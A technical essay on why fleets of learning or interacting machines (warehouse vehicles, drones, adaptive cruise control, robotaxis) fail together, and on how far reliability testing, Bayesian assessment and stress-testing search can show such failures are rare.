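The space is a 19 × 19 grid with a river through the middle. Each agent has to collect two objects of its own, one on each bank, and drowns if it steps into the water. It can cross only on a bridge, which takes two stones put in the same place. An agent that collects both objects scores 1.0 if it crosses on another agent's bridge, 0.9 if it and another agent each contribute a stone, and 0.7 if it builds the whole bridge itself, because each stone it places lowers its score. An agent that never crosses and collects one object scores 0.5.

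Barnes first evolved ten agents, each on its own. All of them could build a bridge by generation 50,000 and kept the ability until the run ended at generation 500,000. She then froze the agents' controllers and put the agents together in pairs. Agent B crossed on its partner's stones when paired with Agent H, often failed to reach its goal with Agent G, and could not reach it at all with Agent F. Agent B's network was the same in all three cases. Some agents walked into the river. The stones their partners had moved put them in situations that had not occurred while they evolved alone.

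When evolution continued over 1.5 million generations in 30 pairs of agents, at least one agent in every pair lost the ability to reach the goal alone. Usually one agent ended up building the bridge while the other used it and gradually lost the ability to build. An agent that had lost this ability would do well in every test with its partner present but fail as soon as the partner broke down.

Barnes uses "volatility", a term borrowed from finance, for the fluctuation of fitness during evolution, and measures it partly by the standard deviation of fitness over time. In a larger experiment with 100 populations, this standard deviation averaged 0.0155 for agents that evolved alone and 0.0589 for those that shared the grid, nearly four times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared runs lasted three times as long. A low figure can also mean that a population is stuck, and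 77 of the 100 populations that evolved alone had not reached the goal by the end.

She also tried two changes to the search. The first gave some weight to preserving established behaviour. It reduced the average in shared runs to 0.0424, although slightly fewer populations reached the goal (46 instead of 50). The second occasionally inserted a random newcomer into the population. Every population then reached the goal, but fitness in the shared runs changed far more often. A manufacturer who looked only at the success rate would choose the second version, even though it is less steady.

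### Training the machines together

The most obvious response is to train the whole fleet together in simulation until it works well, then freeze every controller. No machine learns after delivery, so the non-stationarity is gone. This can work very well among machines that trained together.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race through gates at up to 22 m/s. Policies trained alone all took the same fast line, and in simulated races of four they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Four policies trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, because each had settled on a different line. But when each of these policies raced against copies of itself, the drones completed on average only about 60% of the course before crashing, because each policy had learned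 to avoid only its three training partners.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the general problem that agents trained together often develop arbitrary conventions that only they share. Suppose one manufacturer's vehicles have learned to pass oncoming traffic on the left and another's to pass on the right. Each fleet passes every test on its own, but when two vehicles from different fleets meet head-on, both steer towards the same side of the aisle.

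The effect appears in other tasks too. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams assembled from members of separately trained teams generally did worse than the original teams. The drop was smallest for agents that had never learned to communicate, perhaps because they had fewer conventions that could conflict. By contrast, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that agents trained in the ordinary way did about as well with new teammates as agents trained with a rotating cast of partners. This result comes from a single test environment, and the paper notes that in earlier work some agents went from winning every game to winning none when they met new teammates.

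A manufacturer can prepare a machine to meet unfamiliar ones by training it with a wide variety of others. Geles and colleagues trained a drone-racing policy against its own earlier versions and a fixed pool of 20 other policies, including reckless ones that ignored all other drones. Averaged over simulated races of different sizes, 23.3% of the drones trained this way crashed, compared with 78.0% of those trained alone. In real races with four drones, they completed 91% of the course on average, although that figure comes from only three races. In simulated races with eight drones, twice as many as in training, average completion fell to 56%. The drones also received the exact position and speed of every competitor from a motion-capture system, which a vehicle relying on its own scanner would not have.

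Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, tested unfamiliar partners more directly. Three slow drones had to catch two fast ones, and two of the three pursuers followed policies that the third had never encountered. Methods that train a fixed team together succeeded in at most 40% of simulated runs. Li and colleagues' method, which keeps adding new kinds of partner during training, succeeded in 82%, with a collision rate of 13.67%. When the obstacles were also in unfamiliar places, its success rate fell to 44% and its collision rate rose to 54.67%. The other methods had collision rates between 54.67% and 70%.

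In another series, where teammates came and went during the run, the same method had a collision rate of only about 14% in unfamiliar layouts, so the figures depend heavily on how the test is set up. Four-legged robots did worse, with rates of 33% to 40%. Warehouse vehicles don't chase anything and would probably collide less. Still, a rate of 14% per run is many orders of magnitude above the one dangerous failure in a million hours that performance level d allows. Diverse training helps a machine cope with unfamiliar ones, but the stopping function would still have to prevent injuries.

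### Freezing all but one

A manufacturer who wants some adaptation after delivery could let one vehicle learn while the others stay fixed. As far as the fleet is concerned, that vehicle's environment is then stationary again, so the single-learner proofs apply. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) found that, among agents that route data packets, one learner on its own settled faster and performed better than two learning at the same time.

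Freezing the other agents can teach a learner an extreme response to one fixed behaviour. In the $xy$ game, if the second agent is frozen at $y = 1$, the first one's gradient never changes, so it raises $x$ by 0.1 at every step until it reaches the end of its range. In the warehouse, a vehicle whose frozen neighbours always brake at junctions may learn to enter every junction first and at speed. This causes no collisions until it meets a vehicle that does not always brake. If the owner trains the vehicles in turn, each turn changes the behaviour that the others learned to rely on, and in the $xy$ game agents that take turns never settle.

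An owner can freeze only her own machines. If another manufacturer's vehicle joins the fleet and is the only one still learning, it can learn that the others always brake. If it is frozen too, none of the machines adapt, but Barnes's frozen pairs show that two controllers that each work properly alone may still fail together.

### Giving all machines one objective

If every vehicle receives the same reward, that reward is a potential function for the game. No vehicle can gain at the others' expense, and the convergence theorems apply if the step size is small enough. But how small it must be depends on how many vehicles are learning.

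Suppose four vehicles supply a packing station that should receive 100 pallets an hour. All share one reward, which is highest when deliveries match that number. After each shift, every vehicle changes its own delivery rate by a fraction $k$ of the gap. With $n$ vehicles the gap develops as

$$g_{t+1} = (1 - nk)\,g_t,$$

the same form as the simplified X-15 model. With $n = 4$ and $k = 0.45$, a surplus of 10 pallets becomes a shortage of 8, then a surplus of 6.4, and gradually disappears. Now a fifth vehicle with the same reward and the same learning rule joins. The factor changes from −0.8 to −1.25, so the surplus of 10 becomes a shortage of 12.5, then a surplus of about 15.6, and so on until the vehicles reach their limits. Any one of the five would have improved the result if it had been the only one to adjust.

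A vehicle from another manufacturer may have a different reward. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, replaced a third of the drivers in a simulated city with learning vehicles and gave them six kinds of reward, from altruistic to malicious. The vehicles' effect on the remaining drivers varied greatly with the reward. The owner of a mixed fleet would therefore need to know any new vehicle's reward, which its manufacturer may treat as a trade secret.

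She could ask for less than that. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) suggests analysing how much change in others a learning algorithm can tolerate without losing its optimal result, and how much change it causes. Both are simple to calculate at the packing station. The gap closes as long as the fractions of it that the vehicles correct per shift add up to less than 2. The first four add up to 1.8, so they can tolerate any newcomer that corrects less than 20% of the gap per shift, whatever controller it uses.

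## How networks spread a disturbance from machine to machine

At the packing station, adding a fifth learning vehicle turned a shrinking error into a growing one. Vehicles that don't learn can also make an error grow. Suppose the owner freezes all fifty controllers, and each vehicle on its own steers well, brakes in time and passes every test. A disturbance, such as a brief drop in one vehicle's speed, can still spread in four ways: through one vehicle following another, through several competing for the same space, through messages that arrive late or never, or through a fault that every vehicle shares.

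### Following the vehicle in front

If the leader of a line of vehicles travelling at 2 m/s slows to 1.9 m/s and the next vehicle takes 0.3 s to react, the gap between them shrinks by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 m in that time. If the follower's controller keeps a fixed distance, it must restore the gap by driving more slowly than the leader for a while, for example at 1.8 m/s for 0.3 s. The third vehicle then has to respond to a drop of 0.2 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s.

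A line is string stable if a speed change does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. If every follower multiplies the change by a factor $g$, follower number $n$ changes its speed by

$$\Delta v_n = g^{\,n}\,\Delta v_0 .$$

With $g = 1.05$, a change of 0.1 m/s at the front becomes $0.1 \times 1.05^{50} \approx 1.15$ m/s at the fiftieth follower, more than half of top speed. The sixty-second would have to stop. With $g = 0.95$, the fiftieth would slow by less than 1 cm/s. (In a real line $g$ depends on how rapidly the leader's speed rises and falls, and string stability requires that it never exceed 1.)

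Tests on pairs of vehicles can easily miss this. An engineer would have to notice that the follower slowed by 10.5 cm/s when the leader slowed by 10 cm/s, and she would have no reason to call either vehicle unsafe.

The usual remedy is a time gap, which makes a vehicle keep a greater distance at higher speed. With a time gap of 0.3 s, the follower in the example needs 3 cm less room at 1.9 m/s than at 2 m/s, so it has no distance to regain. Real vehicles need a longer gap because they also take time to change speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, state that, in a simple model, the time gap must be at least twice the vehicle's relaxation time, which is roughly the time it needs to make most of a speed change. They add that studies in the mid-1990s had ruled out fixed-distance following for cars that rely on their own sensors.

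### Field tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed to keep a time gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes. A lead car drove set patterns of speed, and the test car followed with ACC switched on, for more than 1,200 miles in all. The manufacturers' code is secret, so the researchers fitted a model to satellite positioning data from the cars. Leaving out a sensor delay of up to a second, its acceleration is

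$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - T v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v),$$

where $s$ is the distance to the car ahead, $\eta$ the distance at standstill, $T$ the time gap, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ the strength of the car's reactions to distance and to relative speed. The fitted models were string unstable for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest following setting.

The numbers show how far one of the cars was from stability. Without the delay, the general condition in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues becomes, for this model,

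$$k_1 T^2 + 2 k_2 T \ge 2 .$$

A full-size sedan at its shortest setting had $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and $T = 0.82$ s, so the left side is only about 0.59. With the same $k_1$ and $k_2$, the time gap would have to be about 2.5 s to meet the condition, and the sensor delay raises that further. The ISO standard for these systems recommends 0.8 to 2.2 s.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these sedans in a line behind an automated lead car. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its adaptive cruise control works, so its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph along the line, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

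Only the sedan was tested in a real line of cars, so the conclusions about the other six models depend on the fitted equations. The tests also did not compare the cars with human drivers, who cause traffic waves too. Gunter and colleagues caution that ACC might still do better than people.

Most later measurements also found string instability. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a 2020 test in Sweden found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s and clear string instability among five cars from four manufacturers, and a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary had similar results. On public roads, researchers drove seven ACC cars in a line for almost 500 km and found that lines of more than three or four became too unstable, with a risk of collision. In a database of several experiments, however, longer time gaps promoted stability. The seven American-market cars were unstable even at their longest gaps,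 so other factors must matter too. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (September 2026), a paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, still described commercial ACC as not necessarily string stable.

A fixed equation with five fitted parameters reproduces the instability, so learning isn't needed to explain it. Engineers had the theory to foresee it decades ago. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers who accepted slow responses in order to prioritise individual comfort and smooth driving. The third premise of the argument is therefore false, at least for this hazard.

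### Competing for the same space

Deadlock means that each machine in a group is waiting for another member of the group, so none of them can ever move. The four vehicles that gave way to the right at a crossing were deadlocked. The vehicle from the south was waiting for the one from the east, which was waiting for the one from the north, which was waiting for the one from the west, which was waiting for the one from the south.

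If West is missing, North has nobody on its right and goes first, then East, then South. Whichever vehicle is missing, another can go first in the same way, so tests with fewer than four vehicles will never reveal the problem. The problem also becomes much more frequent as traffic grows. If a vehicle is waiting on each side 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four sides are occupied 1/160,000 of the time. At 10%, this happens sixteen times as often.

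Deadlock needs four conditions at once:

1. Only one vehicle can use the contested space at a time.
2. A vehicle keeps what it already has while it waits.
3. Nothing can force it to give that up.
4. The waits form a closed loop.

An engineer can prevent deadlock by removing any one of its necessary conditions. If four vehicles are waiting for one another, letting the one with the lowest serial number go first breaks the loop. That rule fails when vehicles stand nose to tail all the way round a block of racks, because none has room to move, so the traffic system must keep at least one space in the ring free. Safety monitors can also create such a loop if each one holds its vehicle back until another vehicle has moved.

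Something close to this happened on a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, when three driverless Waymo cars blocked the road and residents could not drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of the cars appeared to have touched and the third, coming the other way, seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. InsideEVs calls the incident a mutual deadlock and reports that an apparent service technician moved one car to let another drive on. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymo cars that sat facing each other at a junction until one turned right. This was not a true deadlock, because the cars freed themselves. These accounts rest mainly on bystanders' videos and do not establish why the cars stopped. Ordinary give-way rules would be enough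 to produce both scenes, and there is no evidence that learning or a communication fault caused either.

Machines can also collide when they compete for the same space. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at an Ocado warehouse in Erith, London, where the online grocer runs robots on a grid. According to Logistics Manager, Ocado said that a collision between three robots appeared to have caused the fire. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) records that fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended, that about 800 staff had left before the crews arrived, and that there were no reports of injuries. The crews needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, as Retail Insight Network reported, but still cancelled thousands of orders.

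The company's statement attributes the fire to a collision between three robots but doesn't explain the collision. The Brigade's notice lists the cause as under investigation. A routing error, a lost message, a worn wheel or a failed brake could have caused the collision, so we can't count the case as evidence about learning. It does show that damage can spread without a network, since fire can pass between machines whose software is unconnected.

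### Late and missing messages

A vehicle can follow another more closely if the leader announces its braking by radio than if the follower has to detect it. If two vehicles travel at speed $v$ and brake equally hard, but the second starts $\delta$ later, the gap between them shrinks by $v\delta$. At 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 cm if a radio message takes 0.05 s, and by 60 cm if a scanner and controller take 0.3 s. An owner who trusts the radio might run her vehicles 50 cm apart. If one braking message is lost, the follower has to rely on its scanner and bumps into the leader at about 0.3 m/s, even though its brakes and scanner work as specified.

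Cars that share such data use cooperative adaptive cruise control, which can make a line string stable, though the gap between cars still matters. In the simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 s and stopped growing above 0.4 s. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a four-vehicle line in which each controller could use data from up to two vehicles ahead. The line met the string-stability condition in simulation, and the researchers then ran it with real vehicles, but results from four vehicles are weak evidence about a line of fifty.

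A follower can use the shorter gap safely only if it detects that the radio has gone quiet and drops back before the leader next brakes. Vehicles therefore send short messages at regular intervals even when they have nothing to report. The designer must decide what a vehicle should do when these messages stop. Suppose vehicles reserve a junction by radio. If they treat silence as "free", one lost reservation can send two of them into the junction together. If they treat it as "occupied", a radio failure stops every vehicle that needs the junction.

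The largest stoppage of driverless cars yet reported in China may have resulted from a choice to stop. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on the roads of Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people were trapped for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause, without details.

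The most specific explanation comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. It says the cars lost contact with their cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" rule to stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. The article gives no source for its claim about the lost connection. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. But when the service partly resumed in August, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. A communication failure is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and no account attributes the stoppage to learning.

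The regulatory response fits the communication explanation. 凤凰网 reports that a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated car to use its onboard system to choose a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a lane, but it requires the car to do much more just when it has lost outside help.

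### One fault in every machine

Suppose a warehouse has fifty vehicles, and each breaks down at random once in 1,000 hours and takes ten minutes to clear. Each vehicle is then out of action 1/6,000 of the time, and any two particular vehicles are out together 1/36,000,000 of the time. All fifty would practically never fail at once. But if they all need one server, and the server is down for ten minutes once a year, all fifty stop once a year. Multiplying small probabilities in this way is valid only if the failures are independent, and identical software makes them much less independent.

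A rule shared by many machines can also spread a disturbance, even when no component is faulty. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

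A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If a support team can handle 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, 300 are unanswered after an hour and a new one waits half an hour. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they had worked in smaller outages. Each car that asked for help was behaving cautiously, and the congestion came from many cars asking at once. By Waymo's account, the cause was an ordinary operating rule combined with limited capacity to respond. Delayed replies contributed, but Waymo does not report a broken data link or any role for learning.

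Waymo's remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Shared software can also spread a fault to every car that runs it, and in 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,800 cars because of one. According to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, the fault made cars try to drive through flooded roads, and a creek swept away an empty one. The cars did not have to interact to share the fault, and BGR attributes it to software without mentioning learning.

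An owner can reduce the risk by installing a new version on five vehicles first. If a fault appears on average once in 500 vehicle-hours, running five vehicles for 100 hours gives about a 63% chance of revealing it, while the other forty-five are still safe. But for those 100 hours the warehouse runs two versions, which may interpret the same message differently. The trial is also likely to miss faults that appear only in large groups. If each follower running the new version amplifies speed changes by 5%, a drop of 0.1 m/s grows only to 0.13 m/s by the fifth follower, and the owner will probably approve the version for the whole fleet.

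## How much testing can show before deployment

The fourth premise of the argument is that testing cannot show that failures are as rare as safety requires, at least within a manufacturer's time and budget. If an owner installs new software on five vehicles, runs them for 100 hours and sees no faults, she can use simple arithmetic to work out how rare failures must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. It falls as the rate rises, and reaches 5% when

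$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $T$ failure-free hours is about $3/T$. The owner's trial covered 500 vehicle-hours without a failure, so all she can claim at 95% confidence is that failures occur less than once in about 167 vehicle-hours.

To claim a rate below one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is the boundary between performance levels d and e, a tester needs 30 million hours without such a failure. Fifty vehicles running day and night accumulate about 438,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 68 years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total rises to about 47 million hours, or 108 years.

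Even a fleet that meets the requirement may not pass. If its true failure rate is exactly one per ten million hours, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a failure. If the rate is ten times lower, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, the manufacturer therefore has to build a machine much safer than required.

Three million hours of testing are enough for the weak end of level d, which is one failure in a million hours. The fifty vehicles would need almost seven years, but 1,000 vehicles in twenty closed halls, with dummies for pedestrians, would need 125 days. That is expensive but possible, so the premise is much stronger for level e than for the weak end of level d.

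### Three assumptions that learning fleets break

The rule assumes that the hours are independent, that the controller does not change, and that the test resembles real use.

Fifty vehicles in one building share the same floor, traffic and software. Suppose the danger comes from a jam that forms when a late delivery coincides with a shift change. All fifty vehicles go through the same shift changes, so the engineer has to count the hours the building operates rather than add up the hours of each vehicle. To show that such jams injure someone less than once in ten million hours, she would need to test for more than 3,400 years.

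Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this by separating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure from the overall chance. If a fogged scanner causes ten failures in a row and then clears, a trial with three expected failures contains only 0.3 such bursts on average. The chance of seeing no failures in the trial is then 74%, compared with 5% if failures were independent.

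*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. If the fleet receives a new version every three months, each version accumulates about 110,000 hours, and the rule of three gives a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only level a. A routing policy that learns continuously has a new version after every update, so each version has almost no test record.

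Use also varies from site to site. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert results from one environment to another. Suppose a vehicle hits one in 10,000 of the people who step out in front of it. In a test hall where someone steps out once in 1,000 hours, the rate of hits is 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a customer's warehouse where someone steps out once in ten hours, it is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A fleet can also change its own environment, because people who come to expect the vehicles to stop may step out more often.

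### The arguments of 1993

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a level they call ultrareliability. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

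They then considered several ways to shorten the test, including repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

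Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern of diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early and are left with those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

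Running tests faster than real time helps most when a system makes decisions rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the program above received one input a minute and engineers could test it 1,000 times faster than it normally runs, finding the last fault would still take 42 years. A flight controller, which processes ten or more inputs a second, gains much less.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the system runs once a second and failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If failures are not independent, it could be as high as 10⁻². Tests cannot establish which figure is right. Two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, and a 100-year test would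 probably not reveal it. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent.

This objection also applies to combinations of methods, which the argument in the second section had to rule out. The figure of one dangerous event in 10 million hours in that section's example assumes that steering errors, which occur once in 100 hours, are independent of failures of the stopping function. If one steering error in 1,000 comes from dirt on a scanner that the stopping function also uses, the dirt alone causes a dangerous event every 100,000 hours. A separate scanner removes this shared cause, but a cloud of dust could still blind both scanners.

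Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer without any prior knowledge should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After one year without failure, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. If a manufacturer's design method has produced eight sufficiently reliable products in eight attempts, a similar calculation gives only a 90% chance that the ninth will be sufficiently reliable. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a failure-free test strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

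According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of safety software, but its accompanying guidance describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The 1993 papers allow one exception, which is strong evidence from before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this evidence without requiring the engineer to claim more than she knows. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs little more than a statement that the engineer is, say, 90% confident that the rate is no higher than some very low target. Many sets of probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least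 favourable answer.

For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability $\theta$ the true rate is exactly the target $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it is just above the limit $p$ that she wants to claim, where a test has the most difficulty exposing it. After $n$ clean hours, her confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}, \qquad\text{which reaches 95\% at}\qquad n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

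For the warehouse, let the claim be one failure in ten million hours and the target one in a billion.

| Confidence in the target before the test | Failure-free hours needed | Years for fifty vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 118 |
| 50% | 30 million | 68 |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 17 |
| 94% | 1.9 million | 4.4 |

An engineer who is undecided at the start must test for as long as the rule of three requires, and a sceptic must test for longer. If she started out 95% confident that the rate met the target, she would need no test, because she would already have the confidence she wanted. No amount of testing lets her claim a rate below the target.

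Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. Someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The saving therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The 200 weights of an evolved steering controller give no comparable basis for confidence, so an engineer could justify high confidence in the warehouse vehicle from its stopping function but hardly from its steering.

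Learning weakens this evidence too. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, she needs another 19 million miles without a death. If she is only 80% confident, she needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The 90% confidence applied to the old version, and for the new one she has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. In a fleet that updates itself every night, this doubt would recur with each update.

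The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies safety monitors that either allow a movement or intervene. Such a monitor can brake without need or fail to brake when it should. If the log counts errors without distinguishing these two kinds, even engineers who try to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was an error, because once the vehicle has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

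### Searching for failures

In 1993, Butler and Finelli thought that testing more than ten copies of a system at once would usually be too expensive, but computers can now run many simulated vehicles in parallel. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But most miles are uneventful, so engineers can learn more per mile by choosing difficult ones.

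Ordinary test runs are enough to find common failures. The pursuing robots that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 collided in about 14% of runs in unfamiliar layouts, so twenty such runs would have a 95% chance of showing at least one collision. Directed testing becomes worthwhile when thousands of ordinary runs show no failures.

Search-based testing uses the evolutionary algorithm from the first section to find scenarios in which the controller fails. Each candidate is now a test scenario, defined by, for example, the paths of three pedestrians, the weight of the load and the friction of the floor. The fitness function rewards scenarios in which the vehicle comes close to a person. The search continues until it produces a collision or runs out of time. The engineer can replay any collision and repair the cause.

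Such a search may return very unlikely accidents, such as one in which all the brakes fail just as a person runs out. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely accident instead. A learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, including scanner errors and the pedestrians' movements, and learns to maximise a reward such as

$$R = \sum_t \ln p(x_t) - c\,d,$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$ in ordinary use, $d$ is the vehicle's smallest distance from a person and $c$ is a large constant. The last term is zero if they collide. Suppose one collision requires a running pedestrian (1 in 10,000) and failed brakes (1 in a million), and another a walking pedestrian (1 in 10) and three lost scanner readings (1 in 100 each). Their probabilities are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷, so their rewards are about −23 and −16, and the agent prefers the lost readings.

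If the simulator is accurate, the engineer now knows that the chance of a collision per run is at least 10⁻⁷, but she doesn't have an upper limit. A million other accidents with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each would add up to 10⁻⁴, although none of them would be the most likely one.

### A search against self-organising delivery vehicles

*Risk management for self-adapting self-organizing emergent multi-agent systems performing dynamic task fulfillment* (Hudson and Denzinger, 2014) applied evolutionary search to machines that adapt as a group. Two simulated delivery vehicles on a grid of 11 × 11 points had no central controller and coordinated through signals that spread and faded like scents. An advisory program identified orders that recurred from day to day, worked out a nearly ideal plan for them and gave the vehicles rules, such as ignoring a certain order or going to wait where the next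 one usually appears.

A more cautious version of the advisor first simulated typical days and issued a rule only if it shortened the average route. Hudson and Denzinger then tried to make both versions fail. They searched through lists of timed orders for 100 generations, with 25 lists in each, favouring lists for which the advisor's rules made the vehicles drive further.

They first tested each advisor on the orders it had adapted to. The search found cases in which the original advisor's rules lengthened the route, but in ten attempts it found none for the cautious advisor. They then evolved pairs of order lists, one for the advisor to adapt to and another for the vehicles to encounter afterwards. This search also found cases in which the cautious advisor's rules lengthened the route. Over ten pairs with four orders per list, the vehicles drove on average 66% further than the nearly ideal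 plan when they had no advice, and 190% further when they had the cautious advisor's rules.

In one case, the rules shortened the route for six familiar orders from 76 to 61 grid units. When two unexpected orders also arrived, the rules lengthened the route from 92 to 129 units, mainly because one rule sent a vehicle to collect an order that the other vehicle had already taken. Without that rule, the route was about 90 units.

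Hudson and Denzinger therefore built the search into the advisor, so that it could reject any rule whose worst case exceeded a threshold. The advisor dropped the harmful rule, and the route for the familiar orders grew only from 61 to 62. In another case, the search reduced the loss without removing it. Hudson and Denzinger had set each threshold just below a loss they already knew about, so these were demonstrations rather than blind tests. The study measured distance, not injuries, with only two vehicles. Each full check took about 44 hours on a desktop computer, which would be acceptable once a month but not after every update.

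### Estimating how often failures happen

A search that finds twenty collisions doesn't tell the engineer how often vehicles will collide, because she looked for collisions deliberately. Importance sampling allows her to concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate their rate. She draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ that makes danger common. She then weights each collision by the scenario's probability in ordinary use, $f$, divided by its probability in the test, $q$:

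$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

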